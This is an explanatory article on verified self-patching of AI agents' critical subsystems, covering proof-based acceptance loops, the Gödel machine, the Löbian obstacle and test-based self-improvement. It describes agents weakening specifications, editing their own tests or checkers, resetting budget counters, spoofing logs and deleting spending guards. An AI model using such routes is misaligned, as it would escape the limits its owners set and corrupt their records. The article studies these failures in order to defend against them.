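# Verified program synthesis for AI agents that patch their own critical components

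## What a verified self-patch is and what it must prove

Verified program synthesis produces code together with a machine-checked proof that the code meets a formal statement of its task. Engineers have long used such proofs where a fault could do serious damage, as in compilers and cryptographic libraries. The proofs now have a new use because AI agents rewrite parts of the software that runs them, including parts that hold their permissions or cap their spending. In this approach, an agent may propose any code for such a part but must attach a proof, and a checker outside the agent's control must accept the proof before the code is installed.

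A self-patch is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own code or configuration. How much safety a proof adds depends on which part of the agent the patch changes and what the proof covers.

### The agent and the parts it can change

A large language model by itself only generates text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software runs it in a loop, carries out the actions it requests and feeds the results back. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) calls that software the harness and divides it into eight components: planning; context and memory; tool interfaces; standing instructions; the sandbox, which restricts access to files, the network and processes; the permission model, which determines whether an action runs automatically, needs a person's approval or is forbidden; checks and logs; and the runtime, which handles checkpoints,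 retries and timeouts. The model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, are not part of the harness.

A critical subsystem is a part whose failure removes a safety or security property. The usual candidates are the permission check, the budget, the undo log and the updater that installs new versions. A broken permission check can let the agent delete a customer database, whereas a clumsy routine for trimming the conversation history wastes money. Damage to critical subsystems can build up through edits that each look harmless. Gertler and colleagues give the hypothetical case of an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, and finally disables the approval that governed the tool.

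Agents can change harness code, prompts and configuration, or model weights, and how much can be proved about a change depends greatly on which of these it affects. Program verifiers can work on harness code because it is ordinary program text. Proofs about weights are much more limited because weights change through training, and nobody can write down what each of billions of numbers is for. Prompts are plain-language instructions, and no theorem connects an instruction to what the model does after reading it, so designers who let agents revise their own instructions rely on evidence instead of proof. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), the agent writes a candidate rule after a stall or a regression (a property that held before a change and fails after it), and the rule stays provisional until replays or fresh trials support it.

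*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports a small experiment that illustrates the difference between a rule in a prompt and a rule in code. Shah and Kathrotia kept the model fixed and let an optimizer improve a 142-line harness for repairing Python projects. One variant could only write text rules, and its first rule forbade the agent to finish with an empty or untested change. On an unfamiliar repository, the agent still did so in 30% of runs, compared with 15% for the original harness. Another variant could edit the harness code, and it wrote a routine that blocked the agent from exiting until a test run had succeeded. Unverified exits fell to zero. Each condition had only 20 runs, so the rise from 15% to 30% is six runs instead of three and could be chance. The fall to zero is less surprising because the code prevented most such exits.

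An agent can weaken a verified component through a configuration change that looks harmless. Suppose a spending guard is proved to work for every limit, and the limit is stored in a settings file. If the agent changes the limit from 10,000 to 100,000, the proof still holds. Values like this belong to the specification and need the same protection as the rest of it.

### What a proof covers

A specification formally states what code must do on every permitted input. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of verified algorithms, divides a verified program into the implementation, the specification and the proof artefacts. Proof artefacts are annotations that never run but let the verifier check that the implementation meets the specification.

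Take a guard that lets an agent spend at most 10,000 cents. It stores one number, `spent`, and offers one operation. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the operation could look like this:

```
method Charge(cost: int) returns (approved: bool)
  modifies this
  requires 0 <= cost
  requires 0 <= spent <= 10000
  ensures  0 <= spent <= 10000
  ensures  approved ==> spent == old(spent) + cost
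  ensures  !approved ==> spent == old(spent)
{
  if spent + cost <= 10000 {
    spent := spent + cost;
    approved := true;
  } else {
    approved := false;
  }
}
```

The `requires` lines are preconditions, which the caller must make true before the call. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which the code must make true by the time it returns. The condition 0 ≤ spent ≤ 10,000 appears in both because it is an invariant, a condition on the stored state that every operation must preserve. It holds at the start, when `spent` is 0, so if every operation preserves it, it holds after any sequence of calls.

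A verifier is a program that checks whether code meets its specification for all inputs. Dafny and Verus (which verifies Rust programs) translate the code and the specification into logical formulas and pass them to a solver, which looks for a violation. On the approving branch above, the code has already checked that spent + cost ≤ 10,000, and breaking the invariant would require spent + cost > 10,000. No numbers satisfy both, so the proof succeeds. In Lean, a proof assistant, the author writes the proof as a series of steps, and a small program called the kernel makes the final check that it is valid.

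The agent proposes a patch that speeds up the guard by skipping the check for charges under 100 cents. The agent's tests charge 50 cents to an empty account, charge 99 cents when `spent` is 5,000, and attempt 10,001 cents at once. The patched guard passes all three. But it violates the limit whenever cost < 100 and spent + cost > 10,000, and the solver can find a case such as spent = 10,000, cost = 99. The guard would approve that charge, leaving `spent` at 10,099, and would keep approving charges under 100 cents however high `spent` rose.

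Random testing would probably have missed this. If the balance and the charge each range from 0 to 10,000, there are about 100 million pairs, of which 4,950 break the invariant. That is roughly one in 20,000, so a thousand random tests have about a 95% chance of missing them all.

Proof is also stricter than testing in an unhelpful way, because it can reject correct code. Zhao and colleagues point out that verification fails if the author leaves out a single loop invariant, a condition that must hold on every pass through a loop. The solver can also run forever or return "unknown", because no algorithm can settle every such question.

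The guarantee holds only if the trusted base is correct, which includes the checker, compiler, runtime, operating system and hardware. It also includes arithmetic, because Dafny's `int` is a mathematical integer with no upper bound, while 32-bit integers in some languages wrap around. If someone rewrites the guard in one of those languages and `spent` is 10,000, a charge of 2,147,483,647 cents makes the sum negative, so it passes the test and the guard approves a payment of 21 million dollars. Verus makes the programmer handle conversions between machine and mathematical integers explicitly, and Zhao and colleagues name this as one of the places where language models get stuck. The checker can also have a soundness bug, which is a fault that lets it accept a proof of something false.

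### The acceptance loop

An acceptance check is the condition that a self-patch must meet before installation. It need not be a proof. In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, it was a trial on eight held-back tasks plus a cost cap. One patch raised the agent's turn limit from 12 to 18 and helped on the development tasks, but the check rejected it because it hurt performance on the held-back tasks and exceeded the cap. When the check is a proof, the loop runs as follows.

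1. The agent writes the new code and a proof, and submits both to a part of the harness that it cannot edit.
2. That part runs the verifier on them, using its own stored copy of the specification and ignoring any copy that came with the patch.
3. If the verifier accepts, the updater installs the new version. If the verifier rejects, times out or answers "unknown", the old version stays.
4. The updater keeps the old version and a record of the change, so that the owner can go back.

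The practice of having one party supply a proof and another check it is older than language models. George Necula's "Proof-carrying code" (1997) described how a computer could run a program from an untrusted author by requiring a proof with it. The receiver does not have to trust the author, and checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. *L3M* (2026), a design for self-extending agents, cites Necula's paper.

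Language models already work in loops like this. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), the harness submits each candidate proof to the proof assistant Coq. If Coq rejects it, the harness returns the failing step, the error message and the remaining goals to the agent, repeating the process until Coq accepts a proof or the retry budget runs out. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) comes closer to self-patching. Its agent rewrites its own workflow and tools inside a fixed runtime, and a trusted copy of Lean alone determines whether a theorem counts as proved. But Lean certifies only the theorems the agent produces, while the rewritten agent itself only has to run and pass some basic tests.

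In counterexample-guided synthesis, the verifier returns an input on which the candidate fails, and the next candidate must handle it. If the counterexample is `spent = 10,000, cost = 99`, the agent might refuse small charges when `spent` is exactly 10,000. The verifier then returns `spent = 9,950, cost = 99`. The agent's next version skips the check only while `spent` is at most 9,900, where no charge under 100 cents can reach the limit, and it passes for all inputs. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, measured the effect of counterexamples over 36,864 paired runs of an agent that repairs small Boolean programs. They reduced the number of calls to the verifier but did not change which tasks the agent could eventually get accepted.

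Any such gate will reject some good patches. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, in the fully general setting, no procedure that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The problem comes from candidates whose behaviour depends on the gate's own decision about them. A guarantee is possible when evaluation is limited and the number of proposals is finite and known, but it applies only to the bounded score. The proof-based loop avoids the problem by tolerating missed improvements and checking only whether a patch meets the specification, not whether it is an improvement. The older Gödel machine has the far stricter requirement of proving that each rewrite is beneficial before making it.

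### What the patch has to show

A patch to a critical subsystem must meet the specification without weakening it, carry stored state over correctly, and not change the checker that verifies the patch.

A verifier can directly check whether a patch meets its specification. An old proof does not cover new code, so the code and its proof have to change together. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) applies this to a compiler, where repair agents that change verified source code also update the correctness proof. The compiler's unverified components, such as its text interfaces, have to rely on testing instead. An agent's harness is likely to have a similar mix of verified and unverified components.

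The easiest way to make a proof succeed is to prove less. A new specification is at least as strong as the old one if it permits every call that the old one permitted and, on those calls, guarantees at least as much. In symbols, with *pre* and *post* for preconditions and postconditions, this means pre_old ⇒ pre_new and pre_old ∧ post_new ⇒ post_old. Raising the 10,000 in the guard's postconditions to 100,000 violates the second implication, and a reviewer would probably spot it. A subtler patch adds the precondition spent + cost ≤ 10,000 and deletes the check from the code. The verifier accepts this version because the caller, which is the agent, is now responsible for staying under the limit. This patch violates the first implication. Verifiers also offer commands such as `assume`, which makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. Zhao and colleagues told models not to alter the given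 specification or use such commands, but still found "verified" solutions that relied on these commands, so the gate has to reject them mechanically. These checks don't help if the original specification was too weak, as the guard's is, since a guard that refuses every charge would satisfy it.

State carry-over is easy to forget because the new code can be correct even when the state it starts from is wrong. Suppose the agent has spent 8,000 cents and the new version starts its counter at 0. The agent can then spend another 10,000. Or suppose the new version counts in tenths of a cent, with a limit of 100,000, and reads the stored 8,000 without converting it. It then treats only 800 cents as spent and allows 9,200 more, when it should allow 2,000. In both cases the new state satisfies the new invariant, so the proof must also cover the conversion step and show that the new counter represents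 the same amount of money as the old one.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, work this out for agents that replace, copy and roll back themselves. In their opening example, an agent with a budget of 100 units produces two successors. Each passes inspection and inherits the full budget, so together they can spend 200. Their protocol keeps a ledger outside the agent and enforces c + Σbᵢ ≤ B, where B is the original grant, c is the total that all versions have spent from it, and the bᵢ are the remaining allowances of the active versions. It also switches the old version off and the new one on in a single transaction, since a crash between two separate steps could leave both able to spend.

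Rolling back a patch needs the same care. Suppose the updater takes a snapshot when `spent` is 3,000, the agent keeps spending until it reaches 9,000, and the owner then restores the snapshot. If this resets the counter along with the code, the agent can spend another 7,000, for a total of 16,000 cents. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, the old code returns as a new version with a new authorization, and money already spent still counts. They prove this under ten assumptions. The most demanding is probably that every protected action passes through the ledger's own gatekeeper, so the theorem doesn't cover a payment route that nobody registered.

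An agent that can edit its own checker can satisfy it without getting any better. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) let language models rewrite both a game-playing program and its tests over ten rounds, and measured the program's real performance without showing the models the results. GPT-5.5's programs got a perfect score on its own tests in all five Atari games, but their real score in Pong was −21, the worst possible and slightly below random play. The researchers then added a fixed, hidden check that compared each new version with the previous one and returned only "accept" or "reject". In Breakout, the average real score rose for all six models they tried, from 7.4 to 15.2 for GPT-5.5, though there were three runs per condition and the spread was wide. The hidden check consists of trial games and proves nothing,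 but a verifier should be kept out of the agent's reach for the same reason.

Write-protecting the verifier's files is not enough, because a patch can also reach the checker through the compiler, a library that the specification imports, or the updater. Logs need protection too. Gertler and colleagues recount that during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, agents shared techniques for making the recorded commands differ from the ones that ran. Independent investigators found such spoofing, all of it small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

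Shah and Kathrotia conclude that a harness open to self-modification must never control its own permission boundaries, grader or audit logs. Read strictly, that forbids any self-patch to the permission check. Verified self-patching relaxes the rule only to let the agent write the check's code. The agent still can't change the specification or the verifier. Some designers let the evaluator evolve too. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes one such system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, whose designers object that a fixed benchmark may not stay valid as the agent improves. That is a reasonable objection to benchmarks, which a strong agent can saturate, but it doesn't apply to a spending limit, which stays valid however capable the agent becomes.

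A checker outside the agent's control can still be flawed. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a research agent that edits its own harness, keeps its scoring code where the agent cannot read or change it, and holds back for review any self-modification that produces a suspiciously large gain. Its operator still wrote two scorers that the agent could exploit for a full iteration before anyone fixed them.

A patch can satisfy all four conditions and still surprise its owner. Suppose the agent adds refunds to the spending guard. `Refund(amount)` requires 0 ≤ amount ≤ spent and subtracts the amount from `spent`. The invariant still holds, since the result lies between 0 and the old value, and the specification of `Charge` does not change. Now the agent charges 8,000 cents, refunds 5,000 and charges 6,000. `spent` goes from 8,000 to 3,000 to 9,000, always within its permitted range, but the guard has approved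 a total of 14,000 cents in charges.

Before the patch, `spent` equalled the sum of all approved charges, so the invariant capped that sum as well. Nobody had written this down, because the two amounts could not differ until refunds existed. If the owner meant to limit the money outstanding at any moment, the patch is fine, provided that refunds actually return money, which the code cannot establish. If the owner meant to limit total purchases, the patch is a regression that the verifier could not detect. To enforce that limit, the specification needs a second counter that never decreases, with its own cap, and the verifier would then reject the patch. Zhu and Wang's ledger follows this stricter reading and never subtracts past spending from the lifetime total. Under the same rule, an agent that orders goods on approval and returns most of them would exhaust its budget with little net spending.

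## The Gödel machine: a program that rewrites itself only after a proof

In the acceptance loop described above, the agent cannot modify the checker, and a patch only has to meet its specification. The Gödel machine, an older design, differs on both points. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any of its own software, including its proof checker, once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Schmidhuber named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself. The Gödel machine has stayed largely theoretical, but it makes clear what a proof of improvement would have to contain. It also raises a logical problem that any agent faces when it tries to replace its own checker.

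### How the machine works

A Gödel machine runs on an ordinary computer whose state changes according to fixed rules. The state *s* is everything in memory, including a clock, inputs from the environment, outputs, and the software *p*. At the start, *p* has two parts that share the processor. The problem solver interacts with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for proofs that some other software would do better.

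The owner defines "better" through a utility function *u*. Schmidhuber's standard example is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time *T*:

```
u(s, Env) = expected value of  r(now) + r(now+1) + ... + r(T),  given s and Env
```

*Env* is the state of the environment and *r* is the reward at each step. Time spent searching for proofs lowers this number if it delays reward, so the machine has to account for that time.

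The proof searcher works from axioms stored in *p*. Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory. Reward axioms state which inputs count as reward and what each action costs. Environment axioms limit which inputs can follow which outputs, and may specify only a family of possible probability distributions. The remaining axioms cover arithmetic, probability, the utility function and the machine's initial state, which includes the text of *p* itself. Schmidhuber notes that this is not circular, since a program can contain a routine that prints the program.

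The searcher generates proofs by running small programs called proof techniques, which can change a proof only through six instructions. One appends an axiom, another applies an inference rule to two earlier theorems, and another observes part of the memory and adds a theorem stating what it held at that moment. No instruction can add an unjustified line, so every finished proof is valid. The instructions do the same job as Lean's kernel, except that a Gödel machine may later replace them.

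A proof technique also writes a candidate program called `switchprog`, which would carry out the rewrite. The search succeeds when the last line of the proof is a target theorem of this form:

```
u[ s(t1) with switchbit = 1, Env(t1) ]  >  u[ s(t1) with switchbit = 0, Env(t1) ]
```

`switchbit` is one bit of memory. If it is 1, control passes to `switchprog` at time *t1*. If it is 0, the old software keeps running and searching. The theorem refers to a moment slightly in the future because checking and switching take time, and the machine doesn't switch if too little time remains. If enough time remains, `switchprog` runs and may overwrite everything except the few memory cells that the hardware controls, such as the clock. *2006* (2007), a later summary of the design, states explicitly that a permitted rewrite can even destroy the proof searcher.

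### The optimality theorem

The Gödel machine makes the first change it can prove is an improvement. Schmidhuber's theorem shows that this doesn't sacrifice a larger gain for a smaller one. For any utility function that can be written formally, and assuming the axioms are consistent, starting the current `switchprog` has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative.

The proof is short because the target theorem already contains most of the claim. Its right-hand side is the value of carrying on, which includes the value of every better program the searcher might find later. Suppose the present software earns 1 unit of reward per step with 1,000 steps left, and the searcher has found program A, which earns 2 per step but contains no searcher. Switching to A yields 2,000 units. If the searcher would find program B, which earns 5 per step, after another 100 steps, waiting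 yields 100 + 4,500 = 4,600, so the target theorem for A is false and cannot be proved from true axioms. If finding B would take 900 steps, waiting yields only 900 + 500 = 1,400, so the machine should switch to A even though B is the better program. "Globally optimal" therefore means optimal given the speed of the present searcher and the time left.

The theorem also addresses the worry that a later rewrite could undo the benefit of an earlier one. The left-hand side of the inequality takes into account everything the new software will do, including its future rewrites. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the levels of self-improvement into one.

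Consistency is a weak assumption, though, because consistent axioms can be false. If the environment axioms state that a supplier always delivers within a day, and the supplier sometimes takes a week, the machine can validly prove that it should run its stock down to nothing. The guarantee holds only for the world the axioms describe. Schmidhuber acknowledges a similar gap in the hardware axioms, since real hardware makes errors, and suggests that a realistic version would prove only that statements hold with some probability.

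Optimality doesn't imply safety either. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment that gives the highest reward for repeating one action as fast as possible, where the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. Likewise, a machine rewarded for finished tasks and not penalised for overspending could prove that its spending guard slows it down, and then delete the guard. It could also replace its utility function if the new one is better by the old one's standard. This condition prevents a switch to a bogus function with enormous rewards, as Schmidhuber points out, but it doesn't protect anything that the original function left out.

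### Why the design has stayed theoretical

Some target theorems are easy to prove. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that has begun a long setup phase in a world where pressing a lever always brings a reward. A short proof shows that it should stop preparing and press the lever. In another example, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The machine has no time to plan the best route, but it can prove that leaving now is better than staying hungry. He concludes that limited rewrites may often be easier to justify than total ones. It may also be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the effort, because the proof only has to show which option is better, without computing either utility.

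In these examples, the answer follows almost directly from the axioms. Real changes to an agent are harder to reason about, such as the patch in Shah and Kathrotia's experiment that raised the agent's turn limit from 12 to 18. To prove beforehand whether the change was beneficial, the agent would have needed axioms about the tasks users would bring, the cost of each extra turn, and what the language model would do with turns 13 to 18. The model's behavior depends on billions of learned weights, and nobody knows how to write axioms that describe it. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that formal reasoning can handle uncertainty, but that the required model and proof are hard to obtain for a complex learning system.

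The other side of the inequality, the value of waiting, is hard too. To prove that switching is better than waiting, the machine needs either an upper limit on the value of what its own searcher might still find, or an argument that switching is better whatever the searcher finds.

The search for a proof can also take impractically long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries all proof techniques and divides its time among them according to a prior probability, which is lower for longer techniques. With 50 possible instructions, a particular technique of 20 instructions has probability 50⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁴. If the technique itself takes 1,000 steps to run, the searcher is only guaranteed to finish running it within roughly 10³⁷ steps. A computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 300 billion years. Schmidhuber criticises earlier general problem solvers for hidden constant factors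 far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and argues that a Gödel machine could switch to a faster searcher after proving that the change is useful, but it has to find that first proof with the slow one. A language model can probably guide the search much better than blind enumeration, though even a perfect prover can't derive a benefit that the axioms don't imply.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some real improvements have no proof. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine will ignore them, and replies that humans couldn't prove them either. That is true, but humans also adopt changes they have only tested. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) observe in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that working self-improving systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical estimates. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber himself, describe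 one such system, which grows a tree of self-modified coding agents.

### Proof of benefit and proof of preservation

A verified self-patch only has to preserve a stated property, which is a far smaller obligation than the Gödel machine's requirement to prove that a rewrite is beneficial. For the spending guard, the main condition is the invariant that, for all integers `spent` and `cost` that meet the preconditions, the operation must leave `spent` within its limits.

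Suppose the agent wants to install a faster version of the guard. A proof of benefit would need to establish how often charges arrive, what a saved microsecond is worth and how much reward the agent loses while it searches for the proof. The preservation proof needs only two integers and the guard's code. It requires no facts about the environment or the agent's remaining lifetime, and no comparison with patches the agent might find later.

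The preservation proof also needs to cover only one version of the code, because a checker outside the agent applies the same check to every patch. A Gödel machine's first rewrite may remove the proof requirement, so the proof for that rewrite has to account for everything that follows. With the external checker, the invariant holds through any number of patches if every version preserves it and carries the stored state over correctly.

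Schmidhuber offers a relaxed target theorem that replaces ">" with "≥", so the machine can make any change that provably doesn't reduce utility. The theorem still compares total utility and doesn't require specific properties to be preserved. A patch could therefore remove the spending limit and satisfy the relaxed theorem, as long as expected reward didn't fall.

A preservation proof doesn't rule out useless patches. A patched guard could take ten times as long to approve a charge and still keep `spent` within its limits. The owner can also require the patch to pass ordinary tests of speed and task success. If those tests are poor, the agent may get slower or less capable, but the spending limit still holds.

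In his 2013 post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented a draft paper based on his research with Marcello Herreshoff and gave a reason to use proof for the most dangerous changes. When self-modifications are only tested, each has a separate chance of failure, and the risk accumulates. If each change has an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 changes is about 63%. Proofs from the same axioms mostly share a single risk, that the axioms are false. In practice, each new proof may also be affected by a bug in the checker or a gap in the specification. Still, the argument supports letting an agent try new prompts on the basis of test scores while requiring a proof for any change that could disable its permission check.

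### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Preservation becomes much harder to prove when the new component will also accept patches. Suppose an agent is considering a successor that can approve a change whenever it finds a proof that the change is safe. The old agent must prove that the successor will approve only safe changes. If both reason in the same formal theory *T*, the old agent must prove in *T* that whatever *T* proves is true.

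The notation □φ means "*T* proves φ". This is a statement that a certain finite string of symbols exists, so *T* can express it in arithmetic. Blanket trust in *T* would be □φ → φ for every statement φ. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, implies that if a theory *T* of the usual kind proves □φ → φ, then *T* already proves φ. If *T* is consistent, it therefore cannot prove □φ → φ for every φ, because it would then prove every statement.

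The proof uses three facts about such theories. If *T* proves φ, then *T* also proves □φ, because the steps of the proof can be checked within *T*. *T* proves that □(φ → ψ) and □φ together imply □ψ. *T* also proves □φ → □□φ. Gödel's technique for self-reference gives a sentence ψ for which *T* proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), so ψ is equivalent to "if *T* proves this sentence, then φ". Now assume that *T* proves □φ → φ.

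1. From left to right, the equivalence gives ψ → (□ψ → φ). By the first two facts, *T* proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
2. The third fact gives □ψ → □□ψ, so *T* proves □ψ → □φ.
3. With the assumption □φ → φ, *T* proves □ψ → φ.
4. From right to left, the equivalence turns □ψ → φ into ψ, so *T* proves ψ.
5. By the first fact, *T* proves □ψ. Together with step 3, this gives φ.

To see the problem in the spending guard, let *q* be the faulty patch that skips the check for small charges, and let Safe(*q*) be the statement that *q* preserves the limit. Safe(*q*) is false, and *T* can prove this by working through the verifier's counterexample. Blanket trust in the successor would include the statement "if *T* proves Safe(*q*), then Safe(*q*)". If *T* proved this statement, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove Safe(*q*), which would make *T* inconsistent. So a consistent *T* can't prove that the successor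 will reject even this one bad patch by showing that no proof of its safety exists. The successor will in fact reject *q*, but showing this requires assuming that *T* is consistent, which *T* can't prove.

LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this failure of trust the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine. The optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot prove from those axioms. So it can't simply cite the theorem as a reason to trust a successor that acts on the same axioms. It may still be able to prove that the rewrite doubling the searcher's speed is justified, because it can compare two searchers that find the same proofs without showing that those proofs are reliable.

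*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) develops a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and time, as all real computers have. The problem therefore isn't confined to agents with unlimited proof search, and an agent doesn't avoid it merely by being finite.

### Replies to the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that take an action only after proving that it leads to their goal. They called an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of successors very like itself, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The obvious way to allow this is to give each agent a stronger theory than its successor. An agent that reasons in *T₅* can trust one that reasons in *T₄*, because *T₅* has an extra axiom stating that *T₄* proves only truths. The *T₄* agent can then build a *T₃* agent, and so on down to the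 *T₀* agent, which can build nothing. The agent loses some of its reasoning power with every self-modification.

Their paper offers two constructions that avoid this decline. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) summarises each as producing an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and none has less deductive power than a level set at the start. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded this as a partial answer. Their extension to uncertain environments was very crude because, as the post explains, new evidence can lower the probability of a conclusion that an agent has already acted on, whereas a proved theorem stays proved. Yudkowsky also pointed to the lack of a good rule for agents with limited resources, and objected that Schmidhuber's criterion for switching was "underspecified".

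In the comments on the post, a reader argued that AI could be designed in so many ways that work on any one formal model would probably turn out to be irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that a precise model at least lets people state exactly what it cannot do. The agents that companies build today do not choose their actions by proving theorems, which supports the reader's objection. But an updater that installs code only with a proof fits the model closely, so the obstacle matters for that component.

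*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* proposes a simpler remedy, in which the second agent can conclude that an action is justified but cannot take it. The first agent decides whether to act, and so needs to trust only particular conclusions. The paper suggests that, for a self-modifying program, this could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite. Preventing the agent from rewriting the verifier and the specification is one such restriction.

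Getting around the obstacle too easily creates a different problem. "Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" (Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, 2014) describes an agent that must press a button on some day, but any day will do. Today's version proves that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. A workable rule has to let an agent approve obviously safe successors without letting it justify endless delay, and they found only partial solutions.

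Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" (2015) implements one form of self-trust in HOL4, a working proof assistant for higher-order logic. It adds a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". This does not conflict with Löb's theorem because they assume the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that the ordinary axioms cannot prove it exists. This assumption lets them build a model of HOL inside HOL, in which every statement provable in the ordinary system is true. The extended system is thus stronger than the system whose proofs it accepts, as in the descending chain. To support programs that replace themselves, they assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. The implementation shows that such reasoning can be mechanised, but an owner has to accept assumptions far stronger than anything needed to verify a spending guard.

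A more recent approach, *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), changes the logic. It describes agents whose knowledge is always true but who do not always know whether they know something. This gives up something like the third fact in the proof above, so Löb's theorem can't be derived. The logic may describe human-like reasoners well, but it seems less useful for an updater, because accepting a proof is a finite computation, and any reasonable theory can prove step by step that the computation happened.

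In *Understanding Trust*, Demski returns to agents that maximise expected utility, where the 2013 work was weakest, and sketches basic tiling results for several of them. He asks which properties of an agent persist over time, and wants to establish that an AI system will not be motivated to remove its safeguards, either by modifying itself or by manipulating people. What must be preserved here involves the agent's whole decision process, which is far harder to specify than a limit on a counter.

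### When the patch replaces the checker

A fixed outside checker avoids the obstacle for ordinary patches. The theorem about the spending guard concerns integers and program steps, not provability, and the verifier checks one particular proof of it. Nobody has to prove in *T* that everything *T* proves is true, because the owner already trusts *T* on other grounds, such as its long use by mathematicians. Whether the agent trusts *T* has no effect on what gets installed.

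The obstacle returns when the patch replaces the checker. If the agent has to prove in *T* that everything the new checker accepts is true, it will fail, even if the new checker is an exact copy of the old one. The requirement is too strong. What the owner needs to know is that the new checker is no more permissive than the old one:

```
for every claim φ:
  if the new checker accepts some proof of φ, then the old checker accepts some proof of φ
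```

This is a statement about two programs, and *T* can often prove it. An agent could then install a faster checker for the same logic, and the owner would have as much reason to trust it as the old one. If the new checker adds an axiom that *T* cannot prove, the condition fails. The agent cannot use *T* to determine whether the stronger theory is sound, so a person has to decide whether to accept it.

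Even if the condition is stated correctly, a soundness bug in the old checker could let the agent "prove" that a checker which accepts everything is no more permissive than the old one. Once installed, the new checker would pass every later patch. With an ordinary patch, the same bug would let through one bad component, and the owner could fix the checker before the next patch. Requiring approval from a second, independently written checker would make such a replacement less likely.

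Statistical acceptance checks need a similar boundary. Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that candidate changes cannot modify. A change to that layer needs a separate argument that it is valid, because a certificate issued under the old rule does not authorise a new one.

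## The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors: accepting self-changes on tests and statistics

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Gödel machine's self-rewriting but drops the requirement to prove that each change is beneficial. The system lets a coding agent edit its own harness and judges each new version by its score on programming benchmarks. Several later systems accept changes on similar evidence, and experiments with them show fairly clearly what such checks catch and miss.

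### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The language model's weights never change. The starting agent runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing a file or replacing its entire contents. A fixed outer program runs 80 iterations of the following loop.

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code.
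3. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on SWE-bench the strongest candidates go on to a total of 200.
4. The archive keeps the new agent if it runs and can still edit a codebase.

The last step doesn't require the new agent to beat its parent. Scores matter mainly when the program picks parents. An agent with success rate α and *n* working children gets the weight

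```
w = 1 / (1 + exp(-10 (α - 0.5)))  ×  1 / (1 + n)
```

and the chance of selection is proportional to *w*. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and already has four children has a weight of 0.10. An agent that solves 30% and has no children has a weight of 0.12, so the program is slightly more likely to pick the weaker one. This keeps the search from getting stuck on an early favourite. The line that led to the best agent on SWE-bench included two versions that scored below their own parents.

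The agent cannot edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents. In that respect, the design is closer to the acceptance loop than to the original Gödel machine.

### What the agents gained

The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which asks an agent to fix real faults in Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The changes behind these gains were ordinary engineering, such as a tool that replaces one exact string instead of overwriting the file, and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best.

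The measured gain was larger on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, from 14.0% to 38.0%. Some of the difference from the full-benchmark result is probably luck, because the agent that scores best on 50 tasks is likely to be one that those tasks happened to suit.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also removed parts of the design to see what mattered. Without the archive, each agent could edit only the latest version, and the SWE-bench score reached just 23.0%. When the original agent made every edit, the score reached 39.0%. A single full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, so these comparisons are hard to repeat many times.

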